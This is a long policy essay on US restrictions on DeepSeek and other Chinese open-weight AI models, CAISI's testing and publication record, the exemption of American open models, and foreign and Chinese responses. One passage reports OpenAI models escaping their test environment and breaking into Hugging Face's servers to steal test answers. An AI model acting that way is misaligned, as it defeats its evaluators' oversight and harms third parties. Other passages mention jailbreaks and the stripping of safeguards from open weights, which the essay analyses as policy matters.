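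A defender of the order could reply that a broad rule is easier to enforce, because an agency's technicians would otherwise have to check that each DeepSeek copy was isolated and stayed that way after every software update. Agencies also lose little by giving up DeepSeek for this kind of work, because they can run gpt-oss or another American open-weight model on their own server instead. These are good practical reasons to include self-hosted copies, and probably better ones than Mullin's sentence about malware.

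But the order does not stop the agency from replacing DeepSeek with another Chinese model. Under the order, the agency could delete an isolated copy of DeepSeek and send the confidential notes to Moonshot's service instead, which would create the risk that Mullin described. Other federal rules on cloud services and confidential data should prevent this.

### Why the order names only DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer the order names, although Johnson notes that Moonshot and Alibaba have also worried national security officials. Mullin's main reasons would also apply to the services that Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu run from China, because these companies are subject to the same Chinese law as DeepSeek and their services also receive whatever users type.

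CAISI's results do not explain the choice either. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 in the hijacking tests, but the published results do not show that Kimi K2.6 was clearly safer. If Homeland Security had been worried about hacking ability, Zhipu would have been an obvious company to name. Its GLM-5.3 is more dangerous in an attacker's hands than any DeepSeek model CAISI has tested. That model came out after the order's date but before Homeland Security made the order public. A ban on government use would not have kept attackers from using it, though.

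The explanation is most likely procedural. The council works from referrals about particular suppliers and products, and needs enough material on each to support a recommendation. DeepSeek had been famous since January 2025, and by mid-2026 the council could draw on a congressional investigation of the company, a technical study of its app, and more than a year of agency and state bans. Nobody had collected a comparable public record on Moonshot. If so, orders against other developers could follow as the council reviews them.

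Other parts of the government use different procedures. For example, according to the KSL report, the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new models of Chinese-made consumer routers without considering each maker separately.

Export restrictions cover a different set of companies. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but Homeland Security's order does not mention its models. The order does cover DeepSeek, but in June 2026 the government was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to its trade blacklists, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), an Awesome Capital blog post that repeats a news story based on unnamed sources. If the story is right, officials barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products within weeks of deciding not to restrict American sales to the company.

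A wish to protect American AI companies also doesn't easily explain why officials named DeepSeek. Airbnb and Cursor have used models from Alibaba and Moonshot, so an official who wanted to win back customers for OpenAI and Anthropic would have had at least as much reason to name those two developers. The same is true of an official who wanted to find renamed Chinese models in products that agencies buy.

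### How an agency could trace a derived model

*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as "a major tracking challenge". Part of the difficulty is deciding what to look for. "Developed using DeepSeek implementations" most naturally describes a product with a DeepSeek model inside it, but it could also describe ordinary accounting software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. The second reading has a security rationale, because R1 often wrote vulnerable code in CrowdStrike's tests. But it would be almost impossible to enforce, because the finished software contains no model and its makers may have kept no record of which lines an AI wrote.

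Contractors had the same trouble with the Acronis order. A standard clause in federal contracts forbids them to provide or use a banned supplier's products in their government work, and requires them to check SAM.gov, the federal contracting website, for new orders. National Law Review complained that the rules left contractors to guess what counts as "use", and advised them to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they sell or use anything from Acronis. Such an inquiry is manageable when software is sold under its maker's name. But a US company can download DeepSeek's weights for free and use them in a summarizer sold under its own brand, so searching that company's invoices for "DeepSeek" may turn up nothing.

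Network monitoring, which Mullin recommended, would detect a product that sends text from the agency directly to DeepSeek. It would not detect a seller that receives the text on its own American servers and then forwards it to China, or a copy of the model that runs in the United States and makes no outside connections.

An inspector who can examine the seller's weights has a much better chance of recognizing a model derived from DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's weights are public and the inspector can compare the two sets directly. Retraining usually changes the original weights only slightly, so a derived model should be far closer to DeepSeek's than a model another developer trained from scratch. The number of layers and the list of word fragments the model uses are further clues. The House committees' warning that an adapted model may carry no trace of its origin is close to the truth for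 a customer who can only type in questions, but too pessimistic for an inspector with the weights.

Such a customer could ask about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square in Chinese and look for the usual official phrases. But retraining the model to answer these questions freely, as Perplexity did with R1, removes that clue. Outsiders can sometimes identify the underlying model, as an independent developer did with the Moonshot model in Cursor, but an agency could hardly rely on this for every product it buys.

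Agencies would do better to ask about the base model in their contracts, which could require a seller to name it, report any change to it and let an inspector compare the weights. The "AI bill of materials" that the House committees recommended would provide part of this. It would work best with honest sellers who hadn't thought to mention the model, though the threat of losing a contract might deter some of the others from hiding it.

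Even an honest seller would need a definition of "DeepSeek implementation". The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers is clearly a DeepSeek product, although its base is American. The model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's answers is harder to classify, and a seller could not tell from the order's wording whether it counts. Such a model need not contain any of DeepSeek's weights, so comparing weights would not reveal the connection.

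## Whether American models face the same rule

An agency that deletes its copy of DeepSeek can install an American open-weight model instead, and the White House wants American companies to publish more of them. Critics see a double standard because the government publicly tests Chinese models and may ban them, while it encourages American ones. Whether that is unfair depends on the risk, since some risks come from the developer's government and others apply to any downloaded model.

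### Washington's case for American open weights

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains a section on open models as well as the clause on Chinese ones. Under the plan, developers choose whether to make their models open or closed, and the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models. The Jerusalem Post overstated this when it reported that the plan calls for developers to make open models freely available to anyone in the world.

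The White House argued that open models could become global standards in business and academic research, which gives them geostrategic value, and it wanted the leading ones to be "founded on American values". These are arguments about influence, and the House committees accuse Beijing of much the same ambition. The White House also gave a practical reason, that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to the maker of a closed model. That is a good argument for self-hosting, but it applies equally to a hospital running Alibaba's Qwen on its own machines.

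Federal help since then has been modest. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million, about half of it federal money, to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that builds fully open models for science. The next month the General Services Administration cleared the way for agencies to use Meta's Llama models. But the national security technology strategy that the White House published in August 2026 never mentions open weights in its 24 pages, although it names 15 critical areas and lists 12 subfields under AI and autonomy (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The White House describes the lists as incomplete and still has to publish a separate AI plan, so the omission may mean little.

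American companies have released several well-known open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 (March 2025), Meta's Llama 4 (April 2025) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025). Nvidia's large Nemotron 3 Ultra was available by July 2026, and Meta has since added Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal device. Even so, Hedlin wrote in September 2026 that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. The Manhattan Institute blames the way American companies release their models. Each release is a voluntary one-off, so programmers cannot count on a successor to the model they build on. The leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

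### How the government tests American models

CAISI can download an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's directives. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements allow tests before and after release.

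The public sees little of this work. In late 2024 the predecessor institute published the results of two tests it ran with its British counterpart, one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Since Lutnick renamed the unit in June 2025, it does not appear to have published a stand-alone evaluation of any American model or listed one's shortcomings as NIST did for DeepSeek. Its reports on Chinese models do include American results for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, shows that Anthropic's Mythos Preview is much better at building exploits than GLM-5.2.

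In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a second channel, through which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before its release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA set up the tests, which are classified, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

On August 4, officials described the framework's details to AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are exempt, citing three people familiar with the policy.

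The framework is secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project in September, then declined to produce key documents. The table therefore relies partly on press accounts.

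| | American closed model | American open-weight model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is tested? | The most capable models, by agreement with the developer | gpt-oss, as a comparison; the White House framework exempts open models | Leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai |
| Before or after release? | Both | After | After, although testers reached Kimi K3 before its weights were public |
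| Does the government publish the results? | Mostly as comparisons in reports on Chinese models | Only as comparisons | Yes, in separate reports, but without censorship scores since December 2025 |
| Who may reply? | The developer, in private talks | No known procedure | No known procedure for a CAISI report; few ways to contest an exclusion order |
| What follows from a bad result? | Private repairs or a delayed release; in one case, export controls | Nothing formal | Bad publicity and support for a ban, although Homeland Security's order seems not to cite CAISI |

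An American developer with an agreement can hear about a fault and repair it before the public learns of it. No Chinese developer is known to have such an agreement. The difference is partly technical. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every customer at once, so a private warning protects people. A developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that users switch.

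The treatment of American open-weight models is harder to explain. CAISI could download Nemotron 3 Ultra today, run the same hijacking tests it ran on GLM-5.2 and publish the results. It needs no agreement with Nvidia, and it has done this once before, with gpt-oss.

### The exemption for open models

The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew suggested two likely reasons: anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless", and exempting open models might encourage American companies to build more of them to compete with China's.

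The point about safeguards is weaker than it looks, because the framework is about how well a model can hack, and a model keeps that ability when someone removes its refusals. Warnings about an open-weight model also have to come before release to do much good, because the developer can't withdraw published weights as it could a closed model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks for reasons like these.

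A better defense is that a new American release may not add much danger. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out that if other countries let their developers publish powerful weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. A criminal who can already download GLM-5.3 gains nothing from an American model that is worse at hacking, and the leading American open-weight models do seem weaker. But the argument fails once an American company prepares to publish a model that is better at hacking than GLM-5.3, so a government that relied on it would still need to test each model to find out whether it was better.

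Officials seem aware of this problem. According to Mitchell, they told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) likewise reported that an exempt model might need review later if its abilities improved sharply. Officials do not appear to have announced an extension by early December.

The leniency predates the current contest over open models. Six months before DeepSeek released R1, the Biden White House also saw no need to restrict open models "for now" (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). Commercial rivalry with Moonshot or Z.ai therefore can't fully explain the leniency, though it may explain some of the timing in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the week before officials described the exemption,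 although Mitchell does not report what they discussed. In July the administration was also looking for ways to restrict Chinese open models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Sacks objected that rules should address security risks and not shield American companies from foreign competition.

### Who controls what CAISI publishes

CAISI's measurements of Chinese models look sound, but its recent history gives some reason for concern that someone may be preventing it from publishing its findings about American models.

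In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. In that account, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.

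It is reasonable to worry about a director who would test the models of a company he has just left. But that worry would apply to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and the Commerce Department must have known his employment history when it chose him.

His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, resigned on July 20 after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The department gave no reason for his departure, and Trump's spokesperson declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). In his August letter, Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. That is consistent with the reporting on Burns, but Fall resigned, according to most accounts. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily while the department looked for a permanent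 head. It expected to announce one within weeks but had not done so by November.

The reports of interference with CAISI's publications matter more for the double-standard charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in May the Commerce Department removed a section on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny the report in the response Gizmodo quoted, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's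 AI agenda.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26 to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with "U.S. offerings" and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He also valued its work with American companies but gave no example of a fault it had disclosed in an American product.

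CAISI published again in July and September, but only on Chinese models. Officials may have lifted the pause, or it may never have covered foreign models. They could have had a good reason to exempt foreign models, since a report on an unreleased American model might reveal a company's secrets or give attackers methods to try, while anyone can study GLM-5.2. That reason does not apply to American open-weight models, which anyone can also study.

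Selective publication can mislead even when every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI tested five American and five Chinese models, found serious faults in three of each, and could publish only the Chinese results. A reader would believe that only Chinese models have faults. Nobody outside the government can tell whether anything like this has happened.

CAISI's position has weakened further since the summer. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and by early November it had again stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry,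 while others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more money and attention. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

Money is also a constraint. According to Transformer, CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, and the British institute has almost six times as much. Bills in Congress would write CAISI's duties into law, which would make it harder to sideline. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department because the department's role in promoting American business could conflict with testing American products. The same conflict of aims appears in CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

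### Security powers against an American company

If the government were simply protecting American AI companies, it would hardly have treated Anthropic as it did in 2026.

Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) called the move unprecedented and said the government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries. The dispute began over the terms of the Pentagon's use, not over a hidden fault or a foreign owner, which is a reason not to treat such a label as proof of a technical danger.

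In June the government went further, forcing Anthropic to take its newest models, Mythos and Fable, offline. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had told Bessent that it had found a way to jailbreak them. On June 12 Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to expect a letter imposing export controls. Lutnick said the goal was to get the models taken offline, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official told Axios that Anthropic had considered the problem solved, but that CAISI and the NSA had found its first changes inadequate. The models returned on July 1.

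According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said Anthropic had known about the jailbreak and released Fable anyway, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle among people close to the president and thought CAISI's own tests had little influence on it. CAISI seems to have had more influence afterwards, when officials had to judge the fixes.

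The American government took two of the most valuable American models off the market for almost three weeks because someone could get around their safeguards. It has done nothing as drastic to a Chinese model, mainly because nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, whereas Lutnick could make Anthropic switch off Fable. Mythos was also much better at hacking than any Chinese model available in June, so a failure of its safeguards was more serious.

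The strongest closed American models face the most demanding tests before release, so the simplest version of the charge, that only Chinese models are scrutinized, is false. American open-weight models get the lightest scrutiny.

### Where the charge of a double standard holds

A government can reasonably apply different rules to two models if their origins create different risks. They do when the developer hosts the service, because Chinese intelligence can compel DeepSeek to hand over what a federal employee types. An American company might mishandle the same text, but not on a rival state's orders. Banning DeepSeek's app but not an American equivalent is therefore consistent.

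A model's country of origin also matters for hidden triggers, though there is less evidence for this. A power company can therefore reasonably prefer American weights, even when a Chinese model scores as well on every test.

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI wrote that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust they are. This applies to American models such as Nemotron and gpt-oss as much as to GLM. CAISI described its own refusal scores as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model, because it tried only clever wording and did not edit the weights. American companies accept the general point. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 32 companies and organizations that opposed early restrictions conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

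If Z.ai and Nvidia each released an open-weight model that could build working exploits for half of a set of browser flaws, a criminal could download either one, remove its refusals and do the same damage to a bank. Neither developer could stop him. A government therefore cannot cite Chinese law to justify publishing a warning about the Z.ai model while exempting the Nvidia model from testing.

The framework does not call for Nvidia to work with the government to find out what its model can do before publishing it. A defender of the policy could reply that Washington has other ways to influence Nvidia. Officials can call the company, American courts can hold it liable, and it has more reason than a Chinese company to avoid helping people attack American banks. These influences make a reckless release less likely, but they depend on knowing what the model can do.

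The defender could also point to CAISI's small budget and the instruction to study Chinese models. With $15 million a year, it makes sense to start with the most capable open-weight models, which are Chinese. That is a fair reason to test GLM-5.3 before Nemotron, but not to skip Nemotron altogether, since CAISI has already built the benchmarks and running them on another model would cost little compared with designing them.

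The charge is also partly justified for hijacking, because test results indicate that risk better than a model's country of origin does. An agency that replaces DeepSeek with an American open-weight model newer than gpt-oss has no CAISI hijacking score for the new model.

The Manhattan Institute has proposed a bargain that would close part of the gap. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Congress would grant it to those that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. The proposal's main purpose is to win users back from Chinese models, but it would also require American open weights to be tested before release, though only at companies that wanted the antitrust protection. More simply, CAISI could run its existing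 hijacking and hacking tests on every open-weight model above a certain level of ability, wherever its developer is based, and publish the scores. The government could still ban DeepSeek's app and keep Chinese weights out of the electricity grid.

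## How other countries have responded

Several governments restricted DeepSeek while the US government was still leaving the decision to individual agencies. Most of them have no AI company comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably did not act to protect one. Some of these governments have also encouraged the use of Chinese open-weight models.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

The table lists seven measures from January to July 2025, with the reasons that the authorities gave when they announced them.

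| Authority | Date | Measure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's finance ministry | January 29 | Told staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices | Confidentiality of government documents |
| Italy's data protection authority | January 30 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about what data it collected and where it kept it |
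| Taiwan's digital ministry | January 31 | Barred DeepSeek from government agencies and critical infrastructure | Leaks of data to China |
| Australia's home affairs department | February 4 | Ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea's privacy commission | February 15 | Had new downloads of the app suspended | Breaches of privacy law |
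| Berlin's data protection commissioner | June 27 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Unlawful transfer of personal data to China |
| Czech government | July 9 | Banned DeepSeek's products in state administration | Chinese state access to data on DeepSeek's servers |

The data protection authorities in Italy, South Korea and Berlin acted against DeepSeek's public service. A company in Milan that runs the weights on its own server sends DeepSeek no personal data, so the Italian order does not affect it. Italy's authority had also blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, which makes it hard to accuse the regulator of singling out China. In South Korea, the app returned to app stores in late April 2025 after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and users could see what the company had done wrong and what it had to change.

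Taiwan, Australia and Czechia cited national security when they banned DeepSeek from government bodies, and Taiwan's ban also covered critical infrastructure. They worried that DeepSeek holds users' data where the Chinese state can get it, much the same concern that Homeland Security later included in its order. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called his government's approach "country-agnostic", although the direction named only DeepSeek.

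None of the seven authorities based its decision on tests of the weights, and all of them acted before CAISI published its first evaluation on September 30, 2025. Only the Czech cybersecurity agency addressed the weights explicitly. Its warning exempts DeepSeek's open models if the code is open to inspection and the models run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. India's government made a similar distinction. The day after the finance ministry's advice to staff, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address the privacy problem.

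These governments can't have been copying the American order for civilian agencies, because Australia acted more than 17 months before it and Czechia a year before. Some may have noticed the Navy's warning or the Texas ban, but five of the seven acted within three weeks of one another, soon after the app became popular. Their decisions are good independent evidence that the app was a security problem. They offer almost no support for a ban on self-hosted copies of the model, and the Czech exemption is evidence against such a ban.

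### What British analysts made of the Kimi K3 test

Britain's AI Security Institute worked with CAISI on the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, which placed the model well behind the best American ones in hacking. By signing the report, the British government supported CAISI's measurement of that one skill but took no position on whether anyone should ban the model.

The next day, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, urged the UK government not to follow suit if the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese AI. A ban would fall hardest on British firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American companies. The article cited an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 percent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. This looks like the figure Senator Cotton gave Lutnick, but Cotton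 applied it to American startups in general. If a quarter of startups used open models, for example, only about 20 percent of all startups would depend on Chinese ones.

Chatham House also pointed to an incident reported the same week, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Those models ran on American chips in an American data center, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them. The think tank concluded that a model's origin is of little use to a government deciding how to regulate it, and that Britain should concentrate on testing what models do.

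This argument is strong for dangerous capabilities but weaker for DeepSeek's app, because the developer's location determines which government can demand access to what users type.

### Where Chinese weights have spread

Singapore has the clearest case of official adoption. 闫 reported for Xinhua that AI Singapore, a government-backed program, chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its latest model for Southeast Asian languages. It had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Xinhua's other Asian example, Malaysia, is weaker. According to 闫, the country announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek. A deputy minister did announce such a project, using Huawei's chips, but her office soon withdrew her remarks about Huawei, and the trade ministry said the project was a private company's.

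Aramco Digital, part of the Saudi state oil company, said in early 2025 that it was running DeepSeek in its own data center in Dammam. Later that year, a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. In Uganda, the nonprofit Sunbird AI used Qwen for a model that handles Ugandan languages. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing shrank DeepSeek R1 and said it had removed the model's censorship.

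In all these cases the adopters run or retrain the weights themselves, so they avoid the problem that led Italy and Australia to act. Their doing so does not amount to declaring DeepSeek safe in every respect. The public announcements include little about whether anyone tested for hijacking or slanted answers. Such tests would matter most for models like AI Singapore's, because other developers will build on them.

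Africa is harder to judge because much of the use there seems to be through the app. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and cited the fact that it is free as one reason. A user with a cheap phone and no credit card has few alternatives and cannot run the weights. Such users are exposed to the data risks that led wealthier governments to ban the app from their offices.

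Worldwide figures suggest wide use but are easy to misread. Besides the 41 percent share of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, 闫 cites a count in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, of more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight models. That is more than one for every person on Earth, so automated systems must be downloading the same files repeatedly. The number of variants that users have adapted and uploaded is a better sign of adoption. By March 2026, Alibaba's models had more variants than Google's and Meta's combined, though many variants are experiments that nobody uses.

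China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain favor overseas* (2026) reports that weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter was 14.1 times that of American models in late July 2026. OpenRouter is an American marketplace where programmers can reach many companies' models through one account. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, but the limits of OpenRouter's data are a larger problem. The data leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also measure use in tokens, and an agent that rereads the same files while editing a program can use 5 million of them, as many as several thousand short chats. The ratio therefore reflects the choices of programmers who shop for cheap models more than it reflects the world market.

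Companies that explain a switch to Chinese models usually mention cost. China Daily gives two American examples. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 default tools for its engineers and cut its AI costs by nearly half, though part of the saving came from better routing and caching. Lindy, a San Francisco startup, moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4 after its AI bill exceeded its payroll. Neither example indicates whether the company considered the models' security.

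### Opinion on American motives

There is very little direct evidence of what people in other countries think motivates the American policy. No major survey appears to have covered the question, and governments that depend on the United States for defense or chips have good reason not to speculate in public. Australia and Czechia explained their own bans without commenting on America's.

Most of the available opinion comes from analysts and columnists. Chatham House thought that some of the American measures, including a ban, might help OpenAI and Anthropic "jockey for position" but would do little to control what AI can do. It considered Beijing's approach just as competitive. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary published four days later, argued that if the United States banned Chinese models, everyone else, including attackers, could still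 download them, while American researchers would fall behind. It added that Hugging Face, an American company, had used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its response to the break-in by OpenAI's models.

These writers doubt that restrictions would work, which is different from accusing Washington of bad faith. They are also a small, well-informed group, so their views are not a measure of public opinion in Britain or Southeast Asia.

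### Xi's speech and the new organization

China has tried to turn the popularity of its models into diplomatic influence. On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance at the event. He said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and warned against stretching the concept of national security, which Chatham House interpreted as a criticism of the United States. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that he also supported open-source models and called AI an "international public good".

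At the same time, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement, and 闫 reports that China promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Lim and Wen write that many analysts see the organization as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Signing the agreement does not oblige a country to use Chinese models, so the number of members is a poor measure of how many governments trust the models.

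The speech committed China to open weights less firmly than some listeners thought. Webster notes that the second of Xi's four views on AI called for "security and controllability". The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 Chinese plan, before large language models existed. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Reuters reported that same month that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

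Chinese companies also had practical reasons for publishing their weights. According to Stanford HAI, many began by building on Meta's open Llama models after the United States cut off sales of the best chips in 2022. Webster notes that a company short of chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model, and publishing the weights lets others serve them. USCC calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity. If it was mostly necessity, developers may publish less as they obtain more computing power.

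### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). American and British testers have a similar worry about GLM-5.3.

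Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, posted the limits for large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would cover any model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in ability. The rules would also forbid the export of any model trained on what China classes as "core data".

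What this would mean for a user abroad depends on how the user gets the model.

| What the foreign user wants | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's app, website or API | Outside the controls, even if the model behind it is restricted |
| Weights that the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| New open weights above a limit | License needed, with a simplified or automatic procedure |
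| A private copy of a restricted model on a server abroad | License needed |
| A model trained on "core data" | Export banned |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would exceed the size limit, but Moonshot has already published its weights, so the controls would apply only to a successor of that size. The ranking limit is less predictable, because a model may enter or leave the top ten when an American company releases a new model. A developer might not know until shortly before release whether it needed a license.

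According to AsiaOne, the ministry promised "simplified licensing" for open releases, while *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licenses as automatic. Automatic licenses would only give officials a record of what developers publish, whereas the power to refuse a license would let them control which Chinese models the rest of the world may download. Public comment closed on November 15, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company had confirmed this when Stan reported it.

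Official sources in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) said the draft would protect national security and core technologies while China remained committed to openness. A columnist in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) was less reassured, writing that Beijing was still allowing the flow of models but was making clear that it could stop it.

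That seems right, and it weakens but doesn't refute China's claim to stand for openness. Chinese companies have published better weights than American ones, Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten days after Xi spoke, and the draft leaves existing copies alone. But the government can withdraw openness that requires a license, as the House committees feared when they wrote about dependence. The timing was also awkward. On October 20, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security in the case of DeepSeek, four days after her government had used national security to justify controls on AI exports.

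Stricter controls could also make foreign users less safe. Apps and APIs send users' text to China, and the draft favors them over the weights. If Beijing refused to license a major open release, a foreign company that wanted the model would have to use the developer's own service, the arrangement Italy, Taiwan and Australia objected to.

However, the draft addresses a danger that American policy has not. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, predicted in July that China might come to consider some models too dangerous to release openly (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). Licensing the most capable models would let Chinese officials examine a model like GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it. If China adopts the draft and its officials actually review applications, it will have a firmer check on its open-weight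 developers than the United States has on its own, because the White House framework exempts open models.

### The talks on AI risk

The July commentary on Kimi K3 warned that an American ban on Chinese models would undo "delicate and necessary progress" in talks with Beijing about AI safety. The following months partly tested that prediction, because the United States restricted Chinese AI while negotiating about it.

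In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*). On September 20 he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The system would cover incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (quoted in Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

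Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their Washington summit later that week and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The details were presumably still unsettled, because a week later Brown (2026) described the system as a future US proposal in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

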